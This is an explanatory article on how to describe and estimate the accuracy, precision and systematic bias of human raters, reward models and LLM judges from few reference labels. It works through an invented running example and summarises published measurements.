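# Accuracy, precision and bias of human raters and reward models, and how to estimate them from few labels

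## How a rater's errors are described

A rater is a person or model that judges an AI system's output. Human raters might read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Reward models learn from human judgments to give any response a numerical score, and LLM judges are language models prompted to grade or compare responses. All of these raters make errors, which matter because developers rely on the judgments to decide which of two systems is better and to train the next system.

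Four properties describe a rater. Accuracy is the share of items on which its judgment matches the correct one. Precision is how little its judgments vary when it rates the same item again. Systematic bias is repeatable error in one direction, often linked to a feature such as response length. Expressiveness is how much of a rater's judgment a rating format or reward score can convey. Checking accuracy directly requires reference labels, which are judgments treated as correct and usually come from an expert, a panel or a verifiable answer. These labels are expensive and slow to produce, so there are often few of them.

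### How human judgments train a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and then does more of whatever earned higher rewards. This requires a reward for every output, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People give feedback on examples of the system's behaviour, a model learns to estimate the reward behind that feedback, and the system then trains to maximise the estimate.

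For language models the feedback is mostly a choice between two responses, A and B. The reward model gives them scores r(A) and r(B), and a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference into a probability:

P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The trained model can score millions of responses that no person has read.

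Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces RLHF from games and robotics in 2017 to text summarisation in 2020 and then to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, whose paper contains no evaluation of the reward model. He argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, scoring the quality of a text, though reward models are used to improve a system and metrics to monitor one. The key difference he sees is that metrics tend to be specialised, while reward models tend to assess broad abilities across many tasks. Researchers in the two fields nevertheless rarely cite each other's work.

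To test the overlap, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick which of two translations human evaluators had rated higher. CometKiwi picked correctly in 86% of English-to-Chinese pairs, against 80% for GPT-4o, and in 59% of Chinese-to-English pairs, against 77% for GPT-4o. Metrics, language models and reward models can all be tested this way, by comparing their judgments with a human reference. Thermometers are also checked against a reference, and the theory of measuring instruments applies to raters with few changes.

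### Repeatable error and random error

Take one rater and one item, and suppose that the rater could judge the item many times. Write μ for the item's true value, say its quality on a ten-point scale, and yₜ for the judgment on occasion t. Then

yₜ = μ + b + eₜ

The term b is repeatable error, which this rater makes on this item every time. The term eₜ is random error, which changes from one occasion to the next and averages zero. Metrologists make the same distinction. JCGM, the international committee responsible for the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably in repeated measurements, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably.

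Systematic bias, as defined above, is narrower than JCGM's systematic error because it includes only repeatable errors that push scores in one direction on average. Suppose a rater misreads sarcasm, and so consistently overrates some responses and underrates others. These errors are repeatable, but they may average to zero. If a rater instead adds a point to every long response, the errors are repeatable and raise the rater's scores on average.

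Now let the rater judge the item k times and take the average. The terms μ and b are the same on every occasion, so the average is

μ + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)/k

If the random errors are independent and each has variance σ², the sum of k of them has variance kσ². Averaging divides that sum by k and its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k. The expected squared error of the average is therefore b² + σ²/k, and only the random part shrinks as k grows. With b = 1 point and σ = 1.5 points, a single judgment is typically off by 1.80 points (the square root of 1 + 2.25). Averaging nine judgments reduces that to 1.12 and averaging a hundred to 1.01, but no number of repetitions can bring it below the 1-point bias. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that random annotation error makes real relationships harder to detect, whereas systematic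 error can mislead an analysis even in a large sample.

This derivation depends on the errors being independent. A person who remembers their last verdict on an item will tend to repeat it, including any random error in it. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which never falls below ρσ². To avoid the same problem in laboratories, Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), which adopts an international standard of 1994 word for word, advises coding the specimens so that the operator cannot tell which are identical. The equivalent for raters is to mix repeated items with new ones.

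The same distinction holds when a rater chooses between two responses, although there is no score to average. Let p be the probability that the rater picks the correct response in a given pair. If p is 0.7, a majority vote over five independent judgments by that rater is right with probability 0.84. If p is 0.3, because something about the pair misleads the rater more often than not, the same vote is right with probability 0.16. Repeating the judgment makes the vote more likely to match the rater's usual answer for that pair, even when that answer is wrong.

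*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates how much of the variance in LLM judges' scores is random error. These judges can give the same text different scores because they generate their verdicts by sampling. Two judges scored responses to 29 questions over 50 trials, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores lay within questions. This part is random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, which averaging nine runs would cut to 0.20. The paper attributes the other 55.3% to genuine differences in quality between the responses, but this part may also include bias. In the measurement model, variance between questions is variance in μ + b, so a judge that overrates the same response in all 50 trials adds to it, and rerunning the judge cannot separate bias from quality.

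Random errors in the training labels can also bias a reward model. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Gruber and others that training on error-prone labels induces systematic bias even when the individual errors are unsystematic. For example, suppose that careful raters would pick A over B 90% of the time, which is a score gap of 2.20 under the Bradley–Terry formula, and that careless slips reverse one choice in ten at random. The recorded share is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.52. The reward model still ranks A above B, but it consistently understates the gap.

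### Errors that raters share

Averaging over different raters removes something that averaging over repetitions cannot, namely the part of b that belongs to one rater alone. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked this out for LLM judges who score a system on a benchmark. With n questions, m responses per question and K judges drawn from a panel of N, the variance of the system's average score is

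S/n + G/(nm) + E/(nmK) + (J/K) × (N − K)/(N − 1)

S is the variance between questions, G is the variance between responses to the same question, and E is the leftover noise. J is the variance of the judges' constant offsets from the panel average, and its term does not depend on n, the number of questions. The experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with responses scored from 1 to 10, and five models that both answered the questions and judged the responses. For GPT-5.2's scores, the estimates were S = 0.634, G = 0.076, E = 0.564 and J = 0.339. With one response per question and one judge, the three noise terms add up to 0.016, while the judge term is 0.339. Using ten times as many questions would reduce the noise total to 0.0016 but leave the judge term unchanged.

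A constant offset cancels out of a comparison if it applies equally to every model, but these offsets varied from model to model. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, with itself tied for first place, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen 5.99 and Gemini 3 Flash 8.68. When one randomly drawn judge scored everything, using five calls per question, the top model differed from the panel's in 51% of the resampled trials. Rotating the five judges through the same number of calls reduced this to 20%.

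Zhu and colleagues, however, measure offsets from the panel's own average, which they note cannot reveal a bias shared by all five judges. Gehrmann's figures suggest how large such shared error may be. He asked several LLMs whether a summary was attributable to its source article, and they matched the human label on 70 to 74% of examples. If two judges of that quality erred independently on a yes-or-no question, they would agree about 60% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89% of examples. Agreement between raters is therefore poor evidence that they are right, even though wrong labels may explain some of the gap. The human annotators agreed with one another on only 73% of examples, and where a label is wrong, two correct judges appear to share an error.

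Chew and colleagues split labelling error into parts due to the item, the annotator and the occasion, and estimated all three on 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations. With the consensus label taken as the truth, the log-odds of an error varied most between items (standard deviation 0.74), less between annotators (0.30) and least between occasions (0.22). Most of the structured error would therefore recur if the same people labelled the same items again.

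They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected both the label and the explanation given for it. The variation between items fell almost to zero (0.05), and the variation between annotators rose to 1.19. Four annotators are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, but the reversal is large, and it came from changing the reference while the labels stayed the same. Chew and colleagues allow each annotator a separate true value on questions such as whether a remark is offensive. On such questions, apparent repeatable error against a shared reference may be a stable difference of opinion.

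### Three vocabularies

The words for all this differ from field to field, and two of the most common ones clash.

Social scientists speak of reliability and validity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes reliability as whether a measurement repeats and validity as whether it is correct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same theory to LLM judges and links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

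Engineers and laboratory scientists follow ISO 5725, whose current first part is *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023). It divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of a large number of results is to the true or accepted value, and it is measured by bias. Precision is how close independent results are to one another, regardless of the true value. "Accuracy" once meant only trueness, until it became clear that many people took it to include random error as well. ISO invented the word "trueness" because doctors, lawyers and others objected to "bias".

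In the standard, precision also has meaning only under stated conditions. Under repeatability conditions, the same operator measures the same item with the same equipment within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the operators, equipment and laboratories all differ. In the 1994 text reprinted by Standards Malaysia, a result is y = m + B + e, where m is the general mean for the material, B is the laboratory's own component of bias and e is random error. Repeatability variance is the variance of e, and reproducibility variance adds the variance of B. The same model applies to raters if each rater takes the place of a laboratory. Like the judge offsets in *CyclicJudge*, B is relative to the overall average, so an error common to every laboratory is part of m.

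*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, shows how much the spread of scores can differ between the two conditions. When one LLM judge scored the same sample ten times, the standard deviation was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the quality being tested. Across three different judges, it was between 0.100 and 0.221. *MÖVE* describes the variance between judges as two to four times larger, but those are ratios of standard deviations. The ratio of variances is roughly 5 to 17. Reporting only the rerun figure would make these judges look far more dependable than they are.

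ISO 5725 covers only measurements on a continuous scale, so it fits reward scores better than choices between two responses. For choices, machine learning uses accuracy to mean the share of items a classifier gets right, which is the sense adopted above. It uses precision to mean the share of the classifier's positive verdicts that are correct. If a filter flags 50 responses as harmful and 40 of them are, its precision is 80%, whether or not it would flag the same 50 tomorrow. From here on, precision has only its laboratory sense of consistency on repetition.

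Research on human feedback uses even more terms. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers on human feedback to learning agents and condensed the quality measures they found into seven. Three of these seven correspond to properties in the list of four at the start.

| Quality in Metz and colleagues | What it asks about feedback | Corresponding property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expressiveness | Can people communicate what they intend? | Expressiveness |
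| Ease | How much time and mental effort does it cost? | None |
| Definiteness | Are the measurement, its context and its uncertainty known? | None |
| Context independence | How little does it depend on the circumstances? | None |
| Precision | Does it stay the same over repeated measurements? | Precision |
| Unbiasedness | Is it free of systematic error? | Systematic bias |
| Informativeness | How much does it tell the model about how to update? | None |

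Accuracy has no row of its own. Metz and colleagues include it under precision, along with repeatability, noise and the probability of mislabelling. They define precision as consistency over repeated measurements, but a few lines later they write that high precision means values close to the underlying correct one. A rater with a large b and a small σ meets the first definition but not the second, because they are consistent but wrong, so accuracy needs separate treatment. Metz and colleagues judge expressiveness from the human side, for example by asking people whether the feedback format satisfied them. Expressiveness is also a concern for a reward model, because its single score has to represent everything that people liked or disliked about a response.

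### A running example

Later calculations reuse the following invented data. An expert, a reward model R and a crowd rater H each judged the same 100 pairs of responses once, picking the better response in each. The expert's choice is the reference label. The expert preferred the longer response in 60 pairs and the shorter in 40.

| | Pairs | R matches the expert | H matches the expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
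| Expert prefers the longer response | 60 | 54 | 43 |
| Expert prefers the shorter response | 40 | 24 | 29 |
| All pairs | 100 | 78 | 72 |

R does better than H overall, but not on the pairs where the shorter response is the right choice. A second table shows how the two raters' errors overlap.

| | H right | H wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R right | 62 | 16 | 78 |
| R wrong | 10 | 12 | 22 |
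| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Both raters are wrong on 12 pairs. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect about 6 (0.22 × 0.28 × 100), so some pairs seem to mislead both R and H, or the expert mislabeled a few of them. The tables don't show which. They also don't show how many of H's 28 errors are repeatable and how many are random, because H saw each pair only once. A reward model that computes its score in a single fixed pass gives the same text the same score every time, so all 22 of R's errors are repeatable, and scoring the pairs again would not remove any.

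These 100 pairs are a sample of all the pairs that someone might have drawn, and another hundred would have given somewhat different counts. Statisticians use four terms to describe this.

- The **standard error** of an estimate is the standard deviation it would show over many samples of the same size. For R's accuracy it is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or about 4.1 percentage points.
- A **confidence interval** is a range that a procedure computes from the sample. A 95% procedure produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples; the simplest takes the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors.
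- A **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some stated hypothesis were true. If the hypothesis is that R and H are equally accurate, the p-value is the chance of a gap of six pairs or more in either direction. It is not the probability that they are equally accurate.
- The **bootstrap** estimates a standard error or an interval by computer. It draws 100 pairs at random from the 100 at hand, putting each one back after drawing it, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this some thousands of times; the spread of the results stands in for the spread over fresh samples.

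All four describe the random variation that comes from which pairs were chosen. If the expert tends to favour confident prose, that bias is present in every resample, so the interval around R's 78% will be as narrow as it would be without the bias.

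## How often a rater is right (accuracy)

When a rater chooses between two responses, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rater picks the better one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A reward model picks the response it scores higher, and the size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect its accuracy. When a rater grades single responses as correct or incorrect, accuracy is the share of responses that get the right grade.

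In the running example, the reward model R agreed with the expert on 78 of the 100 pairs, and the crowd rater H agreed with the expert on 72. Whether R is more accurate than H in general depends on how well those pairs represent the ones R will judge later, and on how often the expert was right.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader can fail a correct response or pass an incorrect one, and a single accuracy figure hides which mistake it tends to make. Sensitivity is a rater's accuracy on items whose correct label is "yes" (here, responses that are correct). Specificity is its accuracy on items whose correct label is "no". If a share π of the items are "yes" items, then

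accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, human graders passed 65.8% of the criteria they checked. A grader that passed everything would agree with them about 66% of the time, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

According to *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (Wang, 2025), programs that check a final answer against a known solution tend to reject correct answers written in a different form, such as 180 minutes instead of 3 hours. Reward models are more likely to accept wrong answers. The checking program therefore has high specificity and low sensitivity, and the reward model has the reverse. The program can be more accurate on a set with few correct answers, and the reward model on a set with many, even if their sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

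For pairs, "yes" can stand for any feature that divides them, such as whether the longer response is the better one. With that definition, R has a sensitivity of 54/60 = 90% and a specificity of 24/40 = 60%, while H has 72% and 73%. Putting other values of π into the formula gives the accuracy each would have on a different mix of pairs.

| Pairs in which the longer response is better | R's accuracy | H's accuracy |
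| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (the sample) | 78% | 72% |
| 41% | 72% | 72% |
| 30% | 69% | 72% |

Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, doesn't depend on the mix of pairs. It is 0.50 for R, 0.44 for H, and 0 for a rater who always picks the longer response. But J weights both kinds of pair equally, so a developer can't use it alone to predict which rater will do better on a set where most of the good answers are short.

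R's pattern resembles that of an early OpenAI reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether the model preferred the edited version. The model preferred it 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, these rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.

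Accuracy also depends on subject matter and difficulty. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human preferences on the same pairs, leaving out ties. The stronger model picked the response humans preferred in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs and 73.9% of 195 coding pairs, compared with 70.8% and 57.3% for the weaker model. The stronger model's coding accuracy is only three points above the weaker model's mathematics accuracy, so accuracies from different test sets are weak evidence of which reward model is better.

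### What can serve as the reference

The safest reference is a verifiable answer, such as a proof checked by a program or a forecast whose outcome is known. Most of what raters judge has no such answer, so developers instead use an expert's judgment, the majority vote of a panel, or a label that follows from how they constructed the item.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward-model benchmark of 1,865 prompts, uses several of these at once. A program checks whether each response follows instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote over model answers and checked every item by hand. For factual accuracy, they had two language models judge each response and kept the label only if both agreed. They also prompted a model to write off-topic answers and treated those as wrong. They checked by hand that this procedure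 worked, but did not check every item it produced.

The last two methods let errors through. Wang found an item in the benchmark whose supposedly correct response lacked the required word "married", although the rejected responses contained it. He estimates that about 95% of the labels in the original RewardBench are correct. If this one specialist's estimate is right, a reward model that scores above 95% there agrees with some of the wrong labels.

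Expert labels also vary in how reliable they are as a reference. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but it can also lead two people to the same wrong answer.

### When the reference is sometimes wrong

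Suppose the expert in the running example picks the better response in 90% of pairs, and that R's errors have nothing to do with the expert's. Write a for R's true accuracy. The two agree when both are right, which has probability 0.9a, and also when both are wrong, which has probability 0.1(1 − a), because with only two responses on offer two wrong choices are the same choice. Adding these gives

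observed agreement = 0.1 + 0.8a

R's observed 78% therefore implies a true accuracy of 85%, and H's 72% implies 77.5%. Even a perfect rater would match this expert only 90% of the time. The expert's errors move both observed figures towards 50% and narrow the gap between the raters from 7.5 points to 6.

If the errors are related, the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose the expert is wrong on exactly 10 of the 100 pairs, and R makes the same mistake on x of them. R is then right on 78 − x of the pairs where it matches the expert and on 10 − x of the pairs where it doesn't, so its true accuracy is 88 − 2x percent. With unrelated errors, x averages 1.5, which gives 85% again. R's accuracy is 88% if it shares none of the expert's errors and 68% if it shares all ten.

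Agreement with an expert can even rank two raters in the wrong order. If R shares five of the expert's errors and H shares none, R's true accuracy is 78% and H's is 82%, although R agreed with the expert more often. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, where a classifier that matches 90%-accurate labels 90% of the time could be right on 80% of items or on all of them. They conclude that even a better model of the labelers can't determine which, because the answer depends on how the classifier's errors overlap with the labelers' errors.

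A rater is likely to share errors with the reference when the two have a common origin. RMB, another reward-model benchmark, takes its labels from GPT-4, and Wang notes that the best conventional reward model in its original results, Starling-34B, had trained on data labelled by GPT-4. The scores collected in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) fit his suspicion. Starling scores higher than Nemotron-70B, another reward model, on RMB (72.0 to 64.9) but much lower on RewardBench 2 (45.5 to 76.7). The two benchmarks also test different skills, so shared errors probably explain only part of this reversal.

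### When people legitimately differ

People want different things from an answer, so for many questions neither response in a pair is simply better, although this section has so far assumed that one is. In MultiPref, a data set in which several people judge each pair, *Diffusion Reward Models* found that for 45.6% of pairs, some people preferred one response and others preferred the other.

Resnick and colleagues recommend getting true labels, even if only for a sample, when items have objectively correct labels and a mistake on an obvious item does the same harm as one on a borderline item. No panel, however large, is guaranteed to be an adequate substitute for true labels in that case. If either condition fails, they recommend scoring the rater against one person at a time and averaging the scores. The usual practice of scoring against a majority vote exaggerates consensus. If 60% of people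 would choose A on every item, a rater who always chooses A agrees with 60% of them but scores close to 100% against the majority vote of a very large panel.

Accuracy measured against one person at a time looks low even for an excellent rater, so it needs a point of comparison. Resnick and colleagues propose rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgment scores as well as the rater. To find it, evaluators collect several human labels per item and hold one person out. They score the rater against that person, then score panels of one, two, three and more of the others in the same way to find the panel size that matches the rater's score.

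Suppose that in every pair of responses, 70% of people prefer one and 30% prefer the other. Two people picked at random then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. A majority vote of three people picks the more popular response 78.4% of the time, so it matches a new person with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 61.4%. A panel of five matches a new person 63.5% of the time, and no panel can exceed 70%. A panel of two that breaks ties with a coin toss scores 58%, the same as one person. A reward model that matches individual people 60% of the time therefore falls between a panel of two and a panel of three, and interpolating between their scores makes it equivalent to a panel of about 2.6 people.

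That figure is unreliable when labels are few. With 100 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is about 5 points. At 55% the reward model would be equivalent to 0.6 of a person, and at 65% to about eight people, because each extra panel member adds less to the score than the one before. For the same reason, the estimate is biased upwards, since a chance error that raises the score increases the equivalent panel size by more than an equal error in the other direction reduces it.

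Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three older systems:

- A classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia was worth 7.63 people after they calibrated its probabilities, and 4.24 before. The classifier's developers had put it between three and five, but they scored it against a ten-person majority vote and used a different sample of comments.
- A classifier of news credibility was worth 0.48 of a person, which means that asking one person about 48% of the events and guessing the average for the rest would do as well.
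- Reddit's vote totals, used to predict which of two images people prefer, were worth 2.39 people, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

The third figure rises to 11.41 if the panel's forecast is simply the share of its members who chose each image. That forecast is far too confident when the panel is small, and any rater looks good compared with a panel whose votes are combined badly.

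*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) measured a GPT-5 judge this way, with correlation as the score. The judge was equivalent to about two people, and it tracked the group's average more closely than 29 of the 36 participants did. Averaging several LLM judges added little, perhaps because their errors are less independent than people's. Rater equivalence also depends on who did the labelling, so a judge equivalent to two crowd workers might be equivalent to less than one specialist.

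### Measured accuracy of people and reward models

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues compared their labelers' judgments with their own, leaving out comparisons where either side had no preference. Across the data used to train their reward model, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time (±3 points, one standard error). On one subset of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). The gap is within the margin of error, but it shows that how often experts agree with each other doesn't limit how often labelers can agree with them.

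Researchers have since reported comparable figures for several kinds of work. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts spent over an hour on each blind comparison. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine reward models for video on pairs in which one video came from a deliberately weakened process, so the reference label did not depend on human opinion. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), people checked an automated grader's verdicts on answers to a test of chat assistants' memory.

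| Source | Judgment | People | Automatic rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two news summaries | 66.9% with each other | 66.5% with people |
| *GDPval* | Better of two pieces of work | 71% with each other | 66% with people |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Better of two research reports | 71.4% with each other | 65.7% on held-out pairs |
| *IsoVRBench* | Better of two videos | 84–100% correct, by type of weakening | Below people on every type |
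| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering* | Answer right or wrong | 92.7% with each other | 92.9% with settled human grades |
| *MKA* | Criterion passed or failed | 99.8% with each other | 96.2% with people |

The type of question affects these figures more than the type of rater does. When people choose between two competent pieces of work, they agree about 70% of the time, and automatic raters score up to six points lower. When the question has a definite answer, both score above 90%. The same contrast appears within a single project, *IsoVRBench*, where people spotted the weakened video at least 84% of the time but agreed on only 59.4% of comparisons between three ordinary video generators.

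A grader's measured accuracy on the same task can change with how evaluators choose the items. The 92.9% for the memory test comes from a random sample of 99 answers. On the full packet of 120 answers that people graded, accuracy is 88.3%.

A model can agree with a single expert more often than two experts agree with each other. If 83% of experts favoured the same report in each pair, two random experts would agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always picked the favoured report would match a random expert 83% of the time. The ceiling would be as low as 71% only if experts were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. So the experts' 71.4% agreement in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* doesn't establish a practical upper bound, or show that most of the model's remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs, as the paper infers. The model's 65.7% may leave much more room for improvement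 than the paper suggests.

Percentages from *RewardBench 2* need more care, because in most of it a reward model must pick one correct response out of four, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1, with 98.4 for spotting off-topic answers and 66.3 for following precise instructions. The model gets a prompt right only if it scores the correct response above all three wrong ones, but when it fails, it may still score the correct response above two of them. The 66.3 could therefore mean that it is right on between 66% and 89% of pairs. The average also gives each of six domains equal weight, although precise instructions account for only 160 of the 1,865 prompts. Weighting by prompts would raise the average to 88.7.

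For LLM judges, the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In June 2025, Wang found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4 on the benchmark's mathematics questions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1. In the paper's table, which uses the better of two prompting strategies for each model, Pro scored 89.8 and Flash scored 85.2.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on the benchmark. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, lists QRM-Gemma-2-27B at 76.7 on *RewardBench 2* but 52.3 on a benchmark of human preferences, where guessing gets 50%. The strongest reward model in the list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranges from 70.6 on the same human preference benchmark to 82.6 on one that controls for style. A later section discusses which of these figures matters for training another model.

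Few of these projects compare an automatic rater with ordinary people against a common expert reference. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), does so for work that experts had scored with a rubric. Accuracy is a poor measure for rubric scores because it counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by five. The report instead uses the average distance from the expert score, adjusted so that scales of different lengths are comparable. On school essays, three administrative assistants had an average error of 16%, and GPT-4.1 with a single rubric was 3 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference. On 48 biology answers, three research assistants averaged 14% and GPT-4.1 was 1.5 percentage points lower, which could easily be chance.

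Dev and colleagues describe the human part of this comparison as a small pilot, and three people per task can't represent nonexperts in general. The results do show that anyone who calls a model "as good as a human" needs to specify which kind of human. GPT-4.1 reproduced expert scores at least as well as these assistants did, but the comparison can't show whether it matches an expert, because the experts' scores were the reference.

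### Estimating accuracy with no reference at all

Without reference labels, the pattern of agreement between raters still gives some information about their accuracy. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method for estimating it in 1979. The method starts with provisional labels, such as majority votes, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

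With three raters and two possible labels, a simple version needs only algebra. Assume that each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of item, and that the raters err independently. Raters 1 and 2, with accuracies a₁ and a₂, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Let c₁₂ be twice this agreement minus 1. Multiplying out gives

c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

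The same holds for the other two pairs of raters. In c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃, the terms for raters 2 and 3 cancel, which leaves

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64 and a₁ = 0.9. The same steps give a₂ = 0.8 and a₃ = 0.7. Because the formula gives a square, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would fit equally well. To rule them out, we have to assume that the raters are better than chance.

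The estimates depend heavily on raters making errors independently. If raters 2 and 3, with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, err independently, they are both wrong on 6 items in 100. If they share a misconception and are both wrong on 10, their agreement rises from 62% to 70%. If the other agreement rates stay the same, the estimated accuracies become 0.81 for rater 1, 0.89 for rater 2 and 0.76 for rater 3, which wrongly ranks rater 2 above rater 1.

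In the running example, R and the expert agree on 78 pairs, and H and the expert agree on 72. R and H agree on 74, made up of 62 where both match the expert and 12 where neither does. If we treat the expert as just another rater, the formula gives accuracies of 86% for the expert, 89% for R and 81% for H. The expert comes out below the reward model because R and H agree with each other more often than they would if the expert were always right and their errors were independent. But the same three agreement rates would also arise if the expert is always right and some pairs mislead both R and H, in which case the true accuracies are 100%, 78% and 72%.

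Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a separate sensitivity and specificity for each rater, which suits a rater like R, but with only three raters it can't test the independence assumption. There are seven quantities to estimate (two per rater and the share of "yes" items). Three yes-or-no judgments produce eight possible patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so there are only seven free numbers, and all of them are needed to fit the seven unknowns. More raters would allow a partial check, but it wouldn't detect an error common to all of them.

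Small samples also make the estimates unreliable, because the formula divides by how far two raters' agreement exceeds chance, which may be close to zero. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, raters 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time, with a standard error of about 5 points if measured on 100 items. An agreement rate of 67% would put rater 1's estimated accuracy at 84%, and a rate of 57% would put it at 102%, which is impossible. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and shifting the agreement rate by one standard error either way gives estimates of about 88% to 93%.

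## How much a rater's judgments vary (precision)

Precision is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require reference labels. An evaluator can measure a rater's repeatability by giving the rater the same items again and counting how often the answers match. Published papers more often report agreement between different raters, either people or models, who each judged the items once.

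When a rater contradicts its own earlier answer, the cause is random error. Disagreement between two raters can also come from a repeatable error that only one of them makes, or from a real difference in taste.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Two ratings picked at random would be that close 52% of the time. Different people agreed much less, scoring 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning on a coefficient where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each person seems to have had a fairly steady but different idea of what "similar" means.

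### Judging the same pairs twice

Suppose the crowd rater H from the running example, whose accuracy is 72%, relabels all 100 pairs without remembering the first answers, and repeats the first answer on 80. If all of H's errors were random, H would have a 72% chance of being right on each pair. H would then be right both times on 0.72² = 52% of pairs and wrong both times on 0.28² = 8%, repeating about 60 answers in total. H repeated 80, so H must be reliably right on some pairs and reliably wrong on others.

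To find the split, let pᵢ be the probability that H is right on pair i. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The random variance on that pair is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and two answers differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging over pairs gives

random variance = (share of answers that changed) / 2 = 0.20 / 2 = 0.10

The total variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20. The other 0.10 is variation in pᵢ from pair to pair, so about half of H's error variance is repeatable. All of the reward model R's error variance is repeatable.

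The 80% figure has a standard error of 4 points. A range of two standard errors either way, 72% to 88%, corresponds to a repeatable share of about 30% to 70%.

Two passes also aren't enough to tell how much a majority vote over many passes would help. H might guess at random on 40 pairs and give the same answer every time on each of the other 60, getting 52 of those right. The vote's accuracy would then stay at 72%. Or H might have an 89% chance of being right on each of 78 pairs and an 11% chance on each of the other 22. The vote's accuracy would then reach 78%. Both cases fit the data, and telling them apart would take more passes.

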